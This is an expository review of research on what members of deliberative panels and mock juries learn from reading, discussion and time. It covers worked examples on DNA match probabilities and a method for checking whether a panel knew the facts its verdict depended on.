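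A convenor can make motivated reasoning easier to spot by having panelists write down their standards before seeing the figures. For instance, a panelist might write that screening must save at least five women in 1,000. If she learns that it saves fewer and still supports it, the moderator can ask what changed her mind. She may have a good reason, such as learning that the treatment is less harmful than she had thought. The rise from 21 to 40 percent suggests that deliberation can bring standards and verdicts closer together, but it doesn't show whether panelists changed their verdicts or their standards.

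### Feeling that one understands

After the Danish poll, 80 percent of panelists said the video had prepared them to form an opinion about screening, yet the average panelist knew only one of the four numbers. Some may have decided they needed only the concepts. Others probably thought they understood more than they did, a common error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

Rozenblit and Keil identified the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.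 When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One reason is that they confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* explains. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes most people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different.

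Some features of panels could make the illusion worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that people who watch an explanatory video are particularly likely to overestimate what they have learned. Research reviewed by Gaviria and Corredor found that people also overestimate their knowledge when they think others in their community understand the subject, which may easily happen in a room with three experts. Even graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI, which panelists at home can do at any time.

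Asking panelists to explain a mechanism is the simplest way to detect the illusion. In the Danish poll, a moderator could have asked each person to write down how a woman could end up being treated for a cancer that would never have harmed her. To answer completely, they would need to explain that the mammogram finds a growth and that doctors treat it as dangerous because they can't tell whether it will ever cause illness. Someone who writes only that "the test is sometimes wrong" has confused overdiagnosis with a false alarm, even if they correctly answered the true-or-false item on unnecessary treatment.

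There is good evidence that explaining something makes people more realistic about how well they understand it. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults recognise they have overestimated their understanding once they have to explain it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon has this effect too. So a convenor could ask panelists to explain how a zip works before the briefing, which would encourage them to question their understanding without revealing what the test will cover.

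However, these experiments measured how people rate their own understanding, so they don't show whether panelists who realise they don't understand overdiagnosis will go on to understand it. The best time for the exercise is therefore before the experts answer questions, while panelists can still ask about the step they couldn't explain.

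## What teaches panelists: reading, time and discussion

Panelists may learn from the briefing material, the experts or one another, and a rise in their scores does not show which. Convenors need to know because a booklet costs far less than a weekend of moderated discussion. In the Danish screening poll, nearly all of what panelists learned came from a video. Randomised trials also suggest that much of the gain on factual tests comes from reading, and that deliberation adds a few points or nothing measurable.

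### How a study can separate the effects

The simplest method is to test the same panelists several times, for example at recruitment, after the briefing and after the discussion. The Danish screening poll did this, but its panelists saw the video first and so had less left to learn from discussion.

A reading-only group avoids the problem of order. Researchers randomly assign some people to read the briefing material at home and others to read it and deliberate. Any extra gain among the deliberators then comes from deliberating or from the extra time they spent on the subject. In a stricter design, the readers get the same number of hours to think alone.

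Researchers can also randomise the order of topics. Farrar and colleagues did this in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), an experiment within a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the panelists discussed expanding the local airport and then sharing tax revenue between towns, and the other half discussed the same topics in reverse order. Midway through, each half had deliberated on only one topic, so comparing the halves shows what a session added to the briefing material everyone had received. Deliberation changed opinions more on revenue sharing than on the airport, which was already a prominent local issue. These results concern opinions, but the same design would work for questions that test knowledge.

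Some experiments compare one kind of discussion with another. In *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (2010), Setälä, Grönlund and Herne compared Finnish groups that decided by secret ballot with groups that wrote a joint statement. *Online Deliberation and Its Outcome* (2012) varied the procedure in online discussions and reported gains in knowledge but otherwise modest effects. Such comparisons can show which procedure works better, but not what people would have learned from reading alone.

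### A trial of four methods

The most informative trial, reported in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015), took place in Chicago, Sacramento, Durham and Silver Spring in 2012. In it, 961 people deliberated on whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision, whatever the medical evidence shows, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Another 377 people only read about it.

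Everyone received plain-language material on medical research, the quality of care and its cost. The reading-only group had it at home, and reading it was expected to take an hour. The deliberators also reviewed educational material in their sessions and discussed case studies, such as the choice between a regional hospital that treats many patients and a local one that treats few.

The trial compared four methods:

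- **Brief citizens' deliberation:** Twelve people met once for two hours, without experts.
- **Online deliberative poll:** Twelve people joined four 75-minute sessions, a week apart, and heard recorded answers from three experts.
- **Community deliberation:** Twelve people met twice for two and a half hours. In the week between, they spent about an hour online, where they could question two experts.
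- **Citizens' panel:** Between 24 and 30 people met for 20 hours over two and a half days and questioned seven experts in person.

All five groups answered the same seven knowledge items before and after. The last column of the table shows results adjusted for differences in starting scores and personal characteristics.

| Method | Hours | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Rise (points) | Adjusted advantage over reading (points) |
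|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1 | 39.8 | 47.9 | 8.1 | |
| Brief citizens' deliberation | 2 | 39.6 | 52.2 | 12.6 | 4 |
| Online deliberative poll | 5 | 36.6 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Community deliberation | 6 | 39.3 | 50.9 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Citizens' panel | 20 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 17.2 | 7 |

Only the two-hour and 20-hour methods had a statistically significant advantage over reading. Deliberators gained an average of 12.3 points across all four methods, and readers gained about two-thirds as much without meeting anyone. The 4.2-point difference is about a third of a question per person. Even the citizens' panel's adjusted advantage of 7 points is only about half a question.

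The paper also gives a combined effect of 0.14, which is the sum of the four methods' separate effects. This is easy to misread as 14 points, but the average effect is 3.5 points.

The final scores are low for panels that had studied the subject. The researchers and their expert advisers chose items they considered necessary for meaningful deliberation, but after 20 hours and input from seven experts, the average panelist answered almost half of them incorrectly. Carman and colleagues describe their estimate of learning from deliberation as conservative because the test covered only the reading material, not whatever else the experts explained. Panelists may well have learned more than the test measured, but the scores can't show how much more.

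The small advantage for deliberation may partly reflect who completed the trial. About 83 percent of those assigned to read took both tests, compared with 65 percent of those assigned to deliberate, and people willing to give up a weekend may be keener to learn. The organisers also assigned some late recruits to the reading group without full randomisation, and used weights to correct the resulting imbalance.

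The trial also does not isolate the effect of discussion. Nobody supervised the people reading at home, whereas the deliberators reviewed material with a facilitator. The two-hour groups got their extra 4 points without experts, but those points could have come from a more careful second look at the material rather than from discussion.

### Discussion compared with thinking alone

An experiment in Pittsburgh gave participants the same amount of time whether or not they discussed the issues. Muhlberger (2006), in *Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project*, reports on a study with Lori Weber in which 568 residents spent a day considering the future of the city's schools. They read for 40 minutes and then spent 90 minutes either discussing the issues face to face, discussing them online or thinking about them alone. They repeated this in the afternoon and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions.

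Neither kind of discussion had a significant effect on knowledge. Briand (2006), in *Response to ‘Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project’*, summarizes the result by saying that people who did not discuss the issue "learned just as much". But the study did not test this knowledge beforehand, so it shows only that they ended up knowing about as much as people who discussed it. If the groups started out equally well informed, they learned equal amounts, but how much they learned is uncertain.

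Two other results suggest that people learned mainly by reading. Those who opened more of the reading materials scored higher, with a correlation of 0.24, although more capable or interested people may have opened more of them. Membership in a particular discussion group explained far less than 1 percent of the variation in scores. If panelists had taught one another many facts, groups with well-informed members should have scored higher.

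Muhlberger also describes an Australian citizens' jury whose 12 members gained knowledge while hearing briefings and questioning experts, but not during the discussion that followed. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. The result shows why it helps to separate questioning experts from discussion among panelists, which the trial of four methods did not do.

A much larger British experiment tried to isolate the effect of online interaction. Smith, Wales and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring the ‘deliberative quality’ of an online experimental mini-public*, randomly divided 6,009 people into discussion, information-only and control groups. People in the information-only groups could write posts but could not see anyone else's. The two topics were antisocial behaviour by young people and relations between communities, and the groups switched topics after ten days.

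In the early results on antisocial behaviour, the researchers found no systematic differences in opinion or knowledge between the three groups. But this was a weak test of discussion, because only 1,073 of the 2,004 people invited to discuss logged in, and only 526 posted anything. Those who posted appeared to change their opinions, which is a different effect from learning facts.

People can also correct some beliefs through a short period of research, without a moderator or a group. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four political topics, chosen at random, and used the other two as a comparison. After about 18 minutes with an AI chatbot or 20 with a search engine, people believed true statements more and false ones less, with average changes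 under 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The two methods worked about equally well. The researchers measured agreement with statements, so the results are not comparable with panelists' test scores.

### Everyday conversation as a benchmark

Outside organised panels, people who talk about politics more often tend to know more about it. Amsalem and Nir (2019), in *Does Interpersonal Discussion Increase Political Knowledge?*, combined 163 findings from 134 studies of more than 400,000 people. Across 113 of those findings, the correlation between how often people discussed politics and how much they knew about it averaged 0.15. They estimate that, at this correlation, 58 percent of frequent talkers would count as politically knowledgeable, compared with 42 percent of people who seldom talk about politics. The difference is noticeable, but frequency of discussion accounts for only about 2 percent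 of the variation in knowledge.

This correlation is weaker evidence than a trial, because it doesn't show that talking caused the difference. Someone who already knows a lot about tax may enjoy discussing it, and an interest in politics may lead people both to read the news and to argue about it with friends. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether the conversations came before the knowledge.

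The average correlation was 0.14 in studies that adjusted for other influences, such as education and interest, and 0.21 in studies that reported a simple correlation. Part of the simple correlation may therefore come from those influences. Researchers can adjust only for influences they measure, but random assignment also balances unmeasured ones, apart from chance differences.

The average correlation was also 0.14 in studies that followed people over time, which gives some support to the idea that discussion leads to learning but doesn't rule out other causes. Amsalem and Nir excluded deliberative events because their briefing materials, experts and moderators make them so different from ordinary conversation, so the result is only a rough benchmark for panels. Even habitual conversation seems fairly weakly connected with factual knowledge, so a small effect from a day or two of organised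 discussion should not be surprising.

Discussing politics with people of differing views had a correlation of only 0.10 with knowledge, and this fell to 0.05 or 0.06 after an adjustment for studies that may have gone unpublished. A panel with varied opinions may be fairer and hear more arguments, but these findings give little reason to expect its members to learn many more facts.

### What voters learn from a panel's one-page guide

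If panelists learn largely by reading, a good written summary might teach people who never attend a panel. The Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon established in 2009, applies this idea. A panel of about 20 to 24 voters spends four or five days studying a ballot measure, hears experts and advocates, and writes a one-page guide, which the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet.

Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, combined 13 experiments from Oregon and four other states. The experiments tested 10,872 readers, not panelists, so the results don't show what panelists learned. Researchers randomly chose who would see the guide, and the others saw either the official voter information or nothing. Everyone then judged whether claims about the measure were true or false and said how confident they were, which produced 67,120 scores on 82 claims.

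Scores ranged from −2 for a confident wrong answer to +2 for a confident right one, with zero for "don't know". Readers of the guide scored higher on average. The share of confident correct answers was about 10 percentage points higher with the guide than without it among white voters, and about 7 points higher among Hispanic voters.

Black and Asian voters also gained slightly less than white voters. Differences in prior knowledge or general faith in deliberation did not explain this. Ársælsson and Gastil suggest that voters from minority groups may have doubted that a mostly white panel had considered their concerns, but they did not measure this directly. Voters on middle incomes gained slightly more than some poorer and richer voters, though this result was less certain. The researchers found no difference in gains by sex, age, education or interest in politics, which should reassure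 organisers who worry that written material helps only the well educated.

These experiments show that a page of text can teach voters facts about a measure. They are less useful for judging whether a panel writes a better guide than officials do, because the pooled control group includes people who read nothing. The test also covered claims in the guide, and its scoring rewards confidence as well as knowledge.

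### Does more time help?

The table compares normalised gain with hours in the trial of four methods and some of the events described earlier. The hours are approximate, and those for the Danish screening poll exclude the video.

| Event | Hours | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1 | 0.13 |
| Brief citizens' deliberation | 2 | 0.21 |
| Online deliberative poll | 5 | 0.17 |
| Danish screening poll, conceptual items | 5 | 0.66 |
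| Danish screening poll, numerical items | 5 | 0.17 |
| Community deliberation | 6 | 0.19 |
| Crime poll, Manchester | 11 | 0.20 |
| Citizens' panel | 20 | 0.27 |
| National Citizens' Technology Forum | More than 40 | 0.64 |

The two highest gains were at one of the shorter events and at the longest, both on largely conceptual tests. The two Danish rows show that a test's content can matter more than the event's length, so we can learn little about the effect of time by comparing different events.

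The trial of four methods is a fairer comparison because everyone took the same test. After adjustment, the two-hour method added 4 points to what people learned by reading, and the 20-hour method added 7. The shorter method therefore added 2 points an hour, while the longer method's 18 extra hours added only about one point for every six hours.

These results suggest only weakly that extra time brings diminishing returns. The methods that took five and six hours did slightly worse than the two-hour one, and each estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. The methods also differed in group size, access to experts and whether people met in person. To measure the effect of time properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to shorter and longer versions of the same programme.

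Panelists still missed almost half the questions, so they had more to learn even if returns do diminish. Members of the citizens' panel spent much of their extra time on more case studies, and discussing how to treat obesity may not help anyone remember how researchers compare treatments. An organiser who wanted better scores could use some of those hours to review the facts panelists had missed. But if the panel's task depends more on weighing trade-offs than on remembering facts, the case studies may have been a better use of time.

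### How much panelists remember

Retention looks good in the few polls that measured it. After three months, panelists in the Danish poll on the euro still knew nearly all they had learned, with a referendum campaign to remind them. After a month, panelists in the screening poll still knew most of what they had learned.

Neither poll shows whether people remember more after discussion than after reading alone. Carman and colleagues did not report a later test, and the Pittsburgh study tested people on the day. Discussion may help people retain what they learn, because putting a fact into words can help someone remember it. Suppose readers' scores rise from 40 to 48 percent and fall back to 42 a month later, while deliberators' scores rise from 40 to 52 and fall back only to 50. Discussion's advantage would then grow from 4 points on the last day to 8 a month later. Retesting both groups would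 show whether this happens.

### What discussion can do besides teach facts

One argument for discussion is that expecting it gives people a reason to study. In *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* (2011), Esterling, Neblo and Lazer found that constituents who discussed immigration policy with their members of Congress became better informed, mainly because they paid more attention to the subject outside the sessions. This kind of learning would be easy to miss in Pittsburgh, because even the people who ended up thinking alone had agreed to come to a day of deliberation and may have prepared for it.

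Discussion can also take time away from reading. In the British online experiment, 40 percent of those who posted in the discussion groups opened the supporting materials at least once, compared with 63 percent of those who posted in the information-only groups. Smith and colleagues suggest that members of the discussion groups were distracted by other people's posts. Organisers can reduce this problem by setting aside reading time before discussion opens.

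Talking may also help people work out what the facts mean for a decision. Amsalem and Nir describe how people connect new information with what they already know, while talking and while preparing to talk. This could explain why Smith and colleagues found larger changes of opinion among people who posted in the discussion groups than among those who posted without seeing anyone else's views. But their estimate for people who posted in the groups assumes that reading other people's posts without replying had no effect. If reading alone did have an effect, the estimate includes some of the readers' changes.

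The trial on medical evidence also suggests that discussion affects judgement. Only members of the 20-hour citizens' panel became significantly more willing than readers to put evidence ahead of patients' preferences. Their average score changed only slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, and the change doesn't show that their judgement improved. But it suggests that a long panel can change how people use evidence even when it adds little to their factual scores.

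Panelists may learn most from one another about things they know firsthand. *Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities* reports on 519 people from underserved communities in Michigan, who learned about health disparities but not about health research. This is possibly because panelists could describe unequal treatment from experience but had less to tell one another about how research works. The study had no reading-only group to check this, but participants said in interviews that they were particularly struck by hearing and understanding other points of view.

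Discussion gives panelists a chance to notice errors because they have to explain their ideas to someone else. In Pittsburgh, people's opinions on several school policies seemed to move closer to those of the better-informed members of their group than to those of the less informed, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the British screening juries, false claims also spread through discussion, so this benefit depends on someone being able to correct them.

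To get more from discussion, a convenor could tell panelists before they start reading that each of them will have to explain part of the material to the others. This would give them a reason to read carefully, and an expert could tell from the explanations which points to go over again.

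## How understanding falls as the material gets harder

How much panelists learn from reading and discussion also depends on how hard the material is. Mock juries provide the best controlled evidence, because researchers can show people easier and harder versions of the same trial. In the most detailed of these experiments, jurors followed much of the biology but often misread the probabilities, and discussion did not correct these errors.

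### What makes material hard

The experiment used a 70-minute video of an armed robbery trial that contained most of the usual difficulties. Police found two hairs in the robber's sweatshirt, and experts compared the hairs' mitochondrial DNA with the defendant's. Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the cell nucleus and passes from mother to child. Relatives in the same maternal line share it, so it identifies people less precisely than DNA from the nucleus.

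Jurors had to learn unfamiliar terms such as heteroplasmy, which means having more than one type of mitochondrial DNA. They also had to combine several facts. Two samples from a man with heteroplasmy can differ slightly, so the FBI does not rule out a suspect over a single difference. An estimate of how many men could have left the hairs should therefore include near matches. The FBI's expert left them out and estimated six white men in the area, while the defence expert included them and estimated 57.

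Disagreement between experts can make people doubt all of them instead of helping people decide who is right. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, describes an experiment by Levett and Kovera in which hearing an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the first expert's evidence was sound. She also reports that real jurors name statistics and probability estimates among the hardest parts of their task.

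Material is even harder to understand when it has no everyday parallel. Most people can picture a trait that passes from mother to child, but members of the National Citizens' Technology Forum had to judge implants that send information from one brain to another.

### What mock jurors understood about DNA

For *Science in the jury box* (2011), Hans, Kaye and colleagues showed the trial video to 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware and who then deliberated in 60 juries of eight for an average of 39 minutes. The project's full report, *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004), gives scores for each knowledge item after the video and again after deliberation.

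| What jurors had to recognise | Correct before deliberation (%) | Correct after deliberation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DNA identifies people better | 89 | 89 |
| Mitochondrial DNA does not come from both parents | 84 | 89 |
| Mitochondria are not inside the nucleus | 70 | 67 |
| What heteroplasmy means | 68 | 69 |
| What a match is | 59 | 66 |
| The evidence excludes at least 99 percent of people | 69 | 69 |
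| The match is relevant even though other men could have left the hairs | 51 | 51 |
| The match does not show a 1 percent chance that someone else did it | 43 | 32 |

On the main eight-item scale, which leaves out two of the probability items, the average rose from 5.63 before deliberation to 5.83 after it, or from 70 to 73 percent. The normalised gain is only 0.08, but it measures what jurors learned from deliberation beyond what they had learned from the testimony. Most jurors had heard little or nothing about mitochondrial DNA before the video, so they probably learned most of what they knew from it. Lucky guesses on the true-or-false items also raised both scores.

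Jurors sometimes did better at working out a consequence than at remembering a fact. After deliberation, 90 percent correctly said that the hairs could not have come from a half-brother who shared only the defendant's father. Neither the experts nor the lawyers had explained this, so jurors had to work it out from the rule of inheritance. Fewer knew the simple fact that mitochondria lie outside the nucleus.

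Jurors did worst on the last item in the table, but the result may exaggerate their confusion. In *Statistics in the Jury Box* (2007), Kaye, Hans and colleagues point out that a juror could correctly reach a figure of about 1 percent by combining the match with other evidence. Of the 330 jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99 percent of people, 55 percent agreed that there was a 1 percent chance that someone else was guilty. But so did 39 percent of the 109 who rejected the 99 percent figure and so could not have been misinterpreting it. The difference suggests that about 16 percent of the first group misinterpreted the figure, although Kaye and colleagues call this estimate very rough.

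The fall from 43 to 32 percent is also ambiguous. During deliberation, jurors' median estimate of the chance that the defendant was the robber rose from 80 to 90 percent, so some may have agreed with the statement because they thought him guilty, whatever they thought the DNA showed. Either way, jurors did not learn to interpret the number from 39 minutes of discussion without an expert.

### Notes, notebooks and checklists

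The researchers also tested whether aids would help. Ten juries had none, ten could only take notes, and the other 40 could take notes and had one or more further aids. The further aids were the chance to question experts, a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the DNA, and a notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and the checklist.

After deliberation, juries with every aid averaged 6.14 out of 8, compared with 5.77 for juries with none and 5.44 for those that could only take notes. No combination of aids led to significantly higher scores than having none. Juries with notebooks, checklists or the full set scored higher than those with notes alone, but by less than one item. Hans says that jurors with notebooks and checklists performed better, which is true of only some of these comparisons.

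Jurors may have used the checklist too little for the experiment to show how much it could help. In the conditions that supplied it, 86 percent of jurors said they had reviewed it, but only two of the 20 juries tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. A moderator who led panelists through each question might get better results.

Letting people ask questions is a less reliable remedy, because those who most need an explanation may not ask for one. Jurors with more training in mathematics and science were more likely to ask questions. Most of those who asked none saw no need to, but 8 percent said they did not understand the material well enough to form a question.

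### Why a match can mislead

A simpler case shows why the probability was so hard. Suppose DNA from a crime scene matches a suspect, and one person in 1,000 would match by chance. It is tempting to conclude that there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone else left the DNA. But in a town of 100,000 people, about 100 would match by chance. Assuming that the person who left the DNA lives in the town, the numbers are roughly these:

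| | Match | Do not match |
|---|---|---|
| The person who left the DNA | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else in the town | 100 | 99,900 |

Only about 0.1 percent of the people who did not leave the DNA match it, but about 99 percent of the people who match it (100 of 101) did not leave it. The common error, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to mistake the first percentage for the second. If the match is the only evidence against the suspect, the chance that he left the DNA is about 1 in 101, not 999 in 1,000.

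The opposite error is to dismiss the match because so many other people share it. The match has raised the chance that the suspect left the DNA from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, which matters a great deal once there is other evidence. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability, gives the combined effect when the real source is certain to match:

odds after the match = odds before the match / probability of a chance match

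Suppose other evidence has narrowed the possible sources to 200 equally likely people, including the suspect. Before the DNA match is considered, the odds that he left the DNA are 1 to 199. Dividing by 1/1,000, the probability of a chance match, gives odds of about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83 percent. Counting gives the same answer, because we would expect one true source and only about 0.2 chance matches among the 199 other people.

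People appear to commit the prosecutor's fallacy less often when they are told how many people would match. In earlier research summarised by Kaye and colleagues, 22 percent of people made the error after hearing that an innocent defendant's hair had a 2 percent chance of matching, but only 5 percent did after hearing that 2 percent of the population would match, or about 20,000 people in a city of one million. Kaye and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which people estimated probabilities more accurately when they saw frequencies and the expected numbers of true and false matches.

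Counts can also make it easier to dismiss a match. In the robbery trial, jurors heard that either six or 57 local men could have left the hairs, and the defence lawyer argued that this made the match irrelevant. Before deliberation, 40 percent agreed. During deliberation, one juror rebutted this by pointing out that the 57 men would not all be six feet tall and 170 pounds with a scar on their face. Organisers should give the count and then show how other evidence reduces it. People may still not remember a number presented as a count, as the low numerical scores in the Danish screening poll showed.

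### Making the same case harder

Few experiments vary difficulty directly. In *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence* (Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues, 2001), 120 mock jurors heard versions of one civil trial that differed in how much information they contained and how technical the language was. Verdicts favoured the plaintiffs (the people suing) when the evidence was clear and the language was technical, so technical language did not prevent jurors from reaching the verdict that the evidence supported.

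In an earlier experiment with a videotaped civil trial, jurors processed less of the relevant evidence when there were more plaintiffs. Complex language did not affect their memory but did affect their ability to set appropriate compensation, so a recall test would not have detected the effect.

When people can't follow an argument, they may judge the person making it instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel varied an expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. Mock jurors found the expert with stronger credentials more persuasive when the testimony was complex, but not when it was simple. Relying on credentials can be sensible, but it doesn't help when both sides have well-qualified experts.

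Real jurors seem less preoccupied with credentials. Hans describes a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Only 5.8 percent of their 257 questions to experts were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. The questions show that jurors engaged with the substance, but they don't show what persuaded them. Jurors may also have asked little about credentials because the lawyers had already covered them.

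Verdicts in real trials provide little evidence that complexity leads juries to wrong decisions. In several studies, including one by Heuer and Penrod, judges recorded the verdict they would have given, and they agreed with juries about as often in complex cases as in simple ones. If confusion were producing wrong verdicts, we might expect more disagreement in the complex cases.

But judges may misunderstand the science too, and a juror can reach the same verdict as a judge without following the expert. *Juror comprehension and complexity* questions the general assumption that complexity reduces comprehension. It draws on studies of three jury systems to argue that jurors' difficulties are often specific to the trial and that measures of complexity are problematic.

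Jurors can also make an error that doesn't show in a simple verdict but matters when they have to decide an amount. Hans recounts an asbestos trial in which the plaintiffs had different degrees of lung disease. Their expert said that the disease was progressive, and the defence called nobody to explain that it varies. The jurors understood that the disease can get worse but not how much its course differs between people, so they awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one.

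No study appears to vary difficulty across the full range, from a simple fact to a dispute between experts about something wholly unfamiliar, while keeping the participants, the time and the test the same. Experiments usually compare two levels. For example, *Perceptions of Case Complexity and Pre-Trial Publicity* (Flick and Platania, 2022) compared moderate with high complexity in language and images. The evidence therefore doesn't support a formula for how much understanding falls with each added difficulty.

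A criminal jury decides whether the prosecution has proved something about the past, while a technology panel usually recommends what should happen in the future. In court, lawyers on each side also try to expose weaknesses in the other side's experts, which few panels can arrange. A real jury can send someone to prison, but a mock jury's verdict has no such consequence. In the DNA experiment, 23 percent of the mock juries failed to reach a verdict, compared with about 6 percent of juries in real criminal cases.

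### Citizens' juries on harder subjects

An Italian citizens' jury on prostate cancer screening had to weigh an uncertain benefit against harms that many people have never heard of. *Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* (Mosconi, Colombo and colleagues, 2016) describes the jury of 15 people, recruited from a volunteer group in Modena that supports public health information. The jurors received a 30-page booklet, spent two days with nine experts and then deliberated for four hours with only a facilitator present. All but three concluded that the health service should discourage the PSA test, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer, as individual screening for men aged 55 to 69.

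Nobody rated the booklet or the presentations as insufficient, but a few found the language too technical. One asked for "more plain information", and three of the 13 who finished said they had needed more information to answer the question. A panelist also asked why doctors use the test so widely if the science is against it. Plainer wording would not answer that, because the panelists needed someone to explain why doctors' practice and the research differ.

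The panel's report explains false alarms and overdiagnosis clearly. It says the harms are too great for the number of lives that early detection might save, but it does not give that number. The questionnaire results that Mosconi and colleagues published cover attitudes and opinions of the event, so they don't show whether individual panelists knew the number.

Two British juries in 2019 had five days for a subject that sounds harder still. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues describe how 36 panelists, half in Manchester and half in Coventry, considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. For each of four uses, panelists chose between three systems:

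| Use | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, almost no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The votes show that panelists distinguished between the uses, but they don't show how well panelists understood the systems. The organisers made the task easier by stating how accurate each system was, using figures chosen to offer a clear choice that did not necessarily match real performance. Panelists could therefore weigh accuracy against explanation without knowing how a system learns or how its accuracy is measured.

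One argument for the most accurate kidney system was a comparison with winning the lottery, where you need to know only that you won, not the order in which the balls came up. The comparison makes an unfamiliar subject easier to discuss, but it leaves out that a lottery winner can check the ticket, while a patient can't easily check whether the system has chosen the right kidney. An explanation of the choice might help a doctor notice a mistake. The organisers could have tested whether panelists understood this by asking what would happen if a hospital's patients differed from those the developers had tested the system on.

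### Whether more time makes up for difficulty

The British AI panels met for more than twice as long as the Italian panel, but neither study reports knowledge scores that would show whether the extra days made up for the harder subject. The panelists also received different amounts of help. A panel can cope with very advanced technology if the organisers reduce the question to a choice between clear alternatives, but it can struggle with a familiar blood test if panelists have to sort out the numbers and disagreements themselves.

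Citizens' assemblies on climate change and genome editing meet for many days, but their length alone does not show what their members understood. A climate assembly may have to cover heating, transport, farming and electricity, each with its own costs and technical limits, and the Irish assembly had four other subjects as well. Genome editing is narrower, but panelists still have to think about effects on people not yet born.

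Extra days also help only if organisers spend them on what panelists find difficult. In the trial of four deliberation methods, a much longer programme taught panelists only slightly more. A climate assembly could ask its members to spend an afternoon comparing two estimates of the cost of replacing gas boilers and explaining why they differ. That would probably teach them more about the disagreement than another day of presentations on new topics.

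Researchers could use the DNA case to test how far extra time makes up for harder material. Some panels would hear one undisputed count of possible matches. Others would hear two conflicting estimates and would need to understand heteroplasmy to choose between them. Half the panels in each group would get one day and half four, and everyone would then answer the same questions about what the match implies. If the panels with the harder version scored 20 points lower after one day but only 5 points lower after four, the extra time would have made up for most of the added difficulty. If the gap stayed at 20 points, organisers would do better to simplify the question or give panelists more expert help than to add days.

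## Deciding whether a panel understood enough to judge

A convenor has to work out which facts the verdict depends on, and then find out whether panelists who don't know those facts vote differently from those who do, because a good average score does not show that a panel is ready to vote.

### The decisive-facts test

A hypothetical panel of 15 must decide whether a district should require farmers to leave a 50-metre strip between Bt maize and organic fields. Before the event, the convenor considers whether each statement in the briefing material, if false, would change anyone's vote. If the added gene came from a fungus instead of a bacterium, nobody would have a reason to vote differently, so the convenor can drop that fact. If the strip cost a farmer 30 percent of their income instead of 1 percent, many supporters would reconsider, so the cost is decisive.

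Some facts matter only in combination. It makes little difference that 20 seeds in 1,000 carry the gene unless buyers turn away organic maize at that level, so the convenor should also try reversing facts in pairs. In this example four facts survive. The panel rejects the strip by nine votes to six, and the convenor compares the votes with each panelist's answers:

| Decisive fact (invented figures) | Panelists who know it | Of these, voted for the strip | Panelists who don't | Of these, voted for the strip |
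|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a strip, about 20 seeds in 1,000 in the nearest organic rows carry the gene | 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| With a strip, about 2 in 1,000 do | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers reject organic maize above 9 in 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| The strip costs the farmer about 1 percent of income | 5 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Only five of the fifteen panelists know the cost, even though the average score is 60 percent. Four of those five want the strip, compared with two of the ten who don't know the cost. If the ten had voted in the same proportion as the five, the strip would have won by twelve to three.

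With so few people, this could be a coincidence. If knowing the cost had nothing to do with the vote, at least four of the five would still be supporters about one time in twenty, and the convenor is comparing four facts, which makes a coincidence on at least one of them more likely. The five may also differ from the others in some other way. Perhaps they are keen gardeners who read the booklet closely and sympathise with organic growers.

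The convenor can settle this without statistics by telling all 15 panelists the cost and holding another ballot. If the strip now wins by eleven to four, the first verdict resulted from ignorance of the cost. If the vote stays at nine to six against, the opponents had some other reason, such as disliking rules about what farmers may plant, and their ignorance of the cost did not change the verdict.

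The margin of the vote also matters. Two panelists switching sides would reverse a nine-to-six vote, but it would take seven to reverse a vote of fourteen to one. A nearly unanimous panel can therefore have more gaps in its knowledge and still understand enough to judge, unless most of its members have the same gap.

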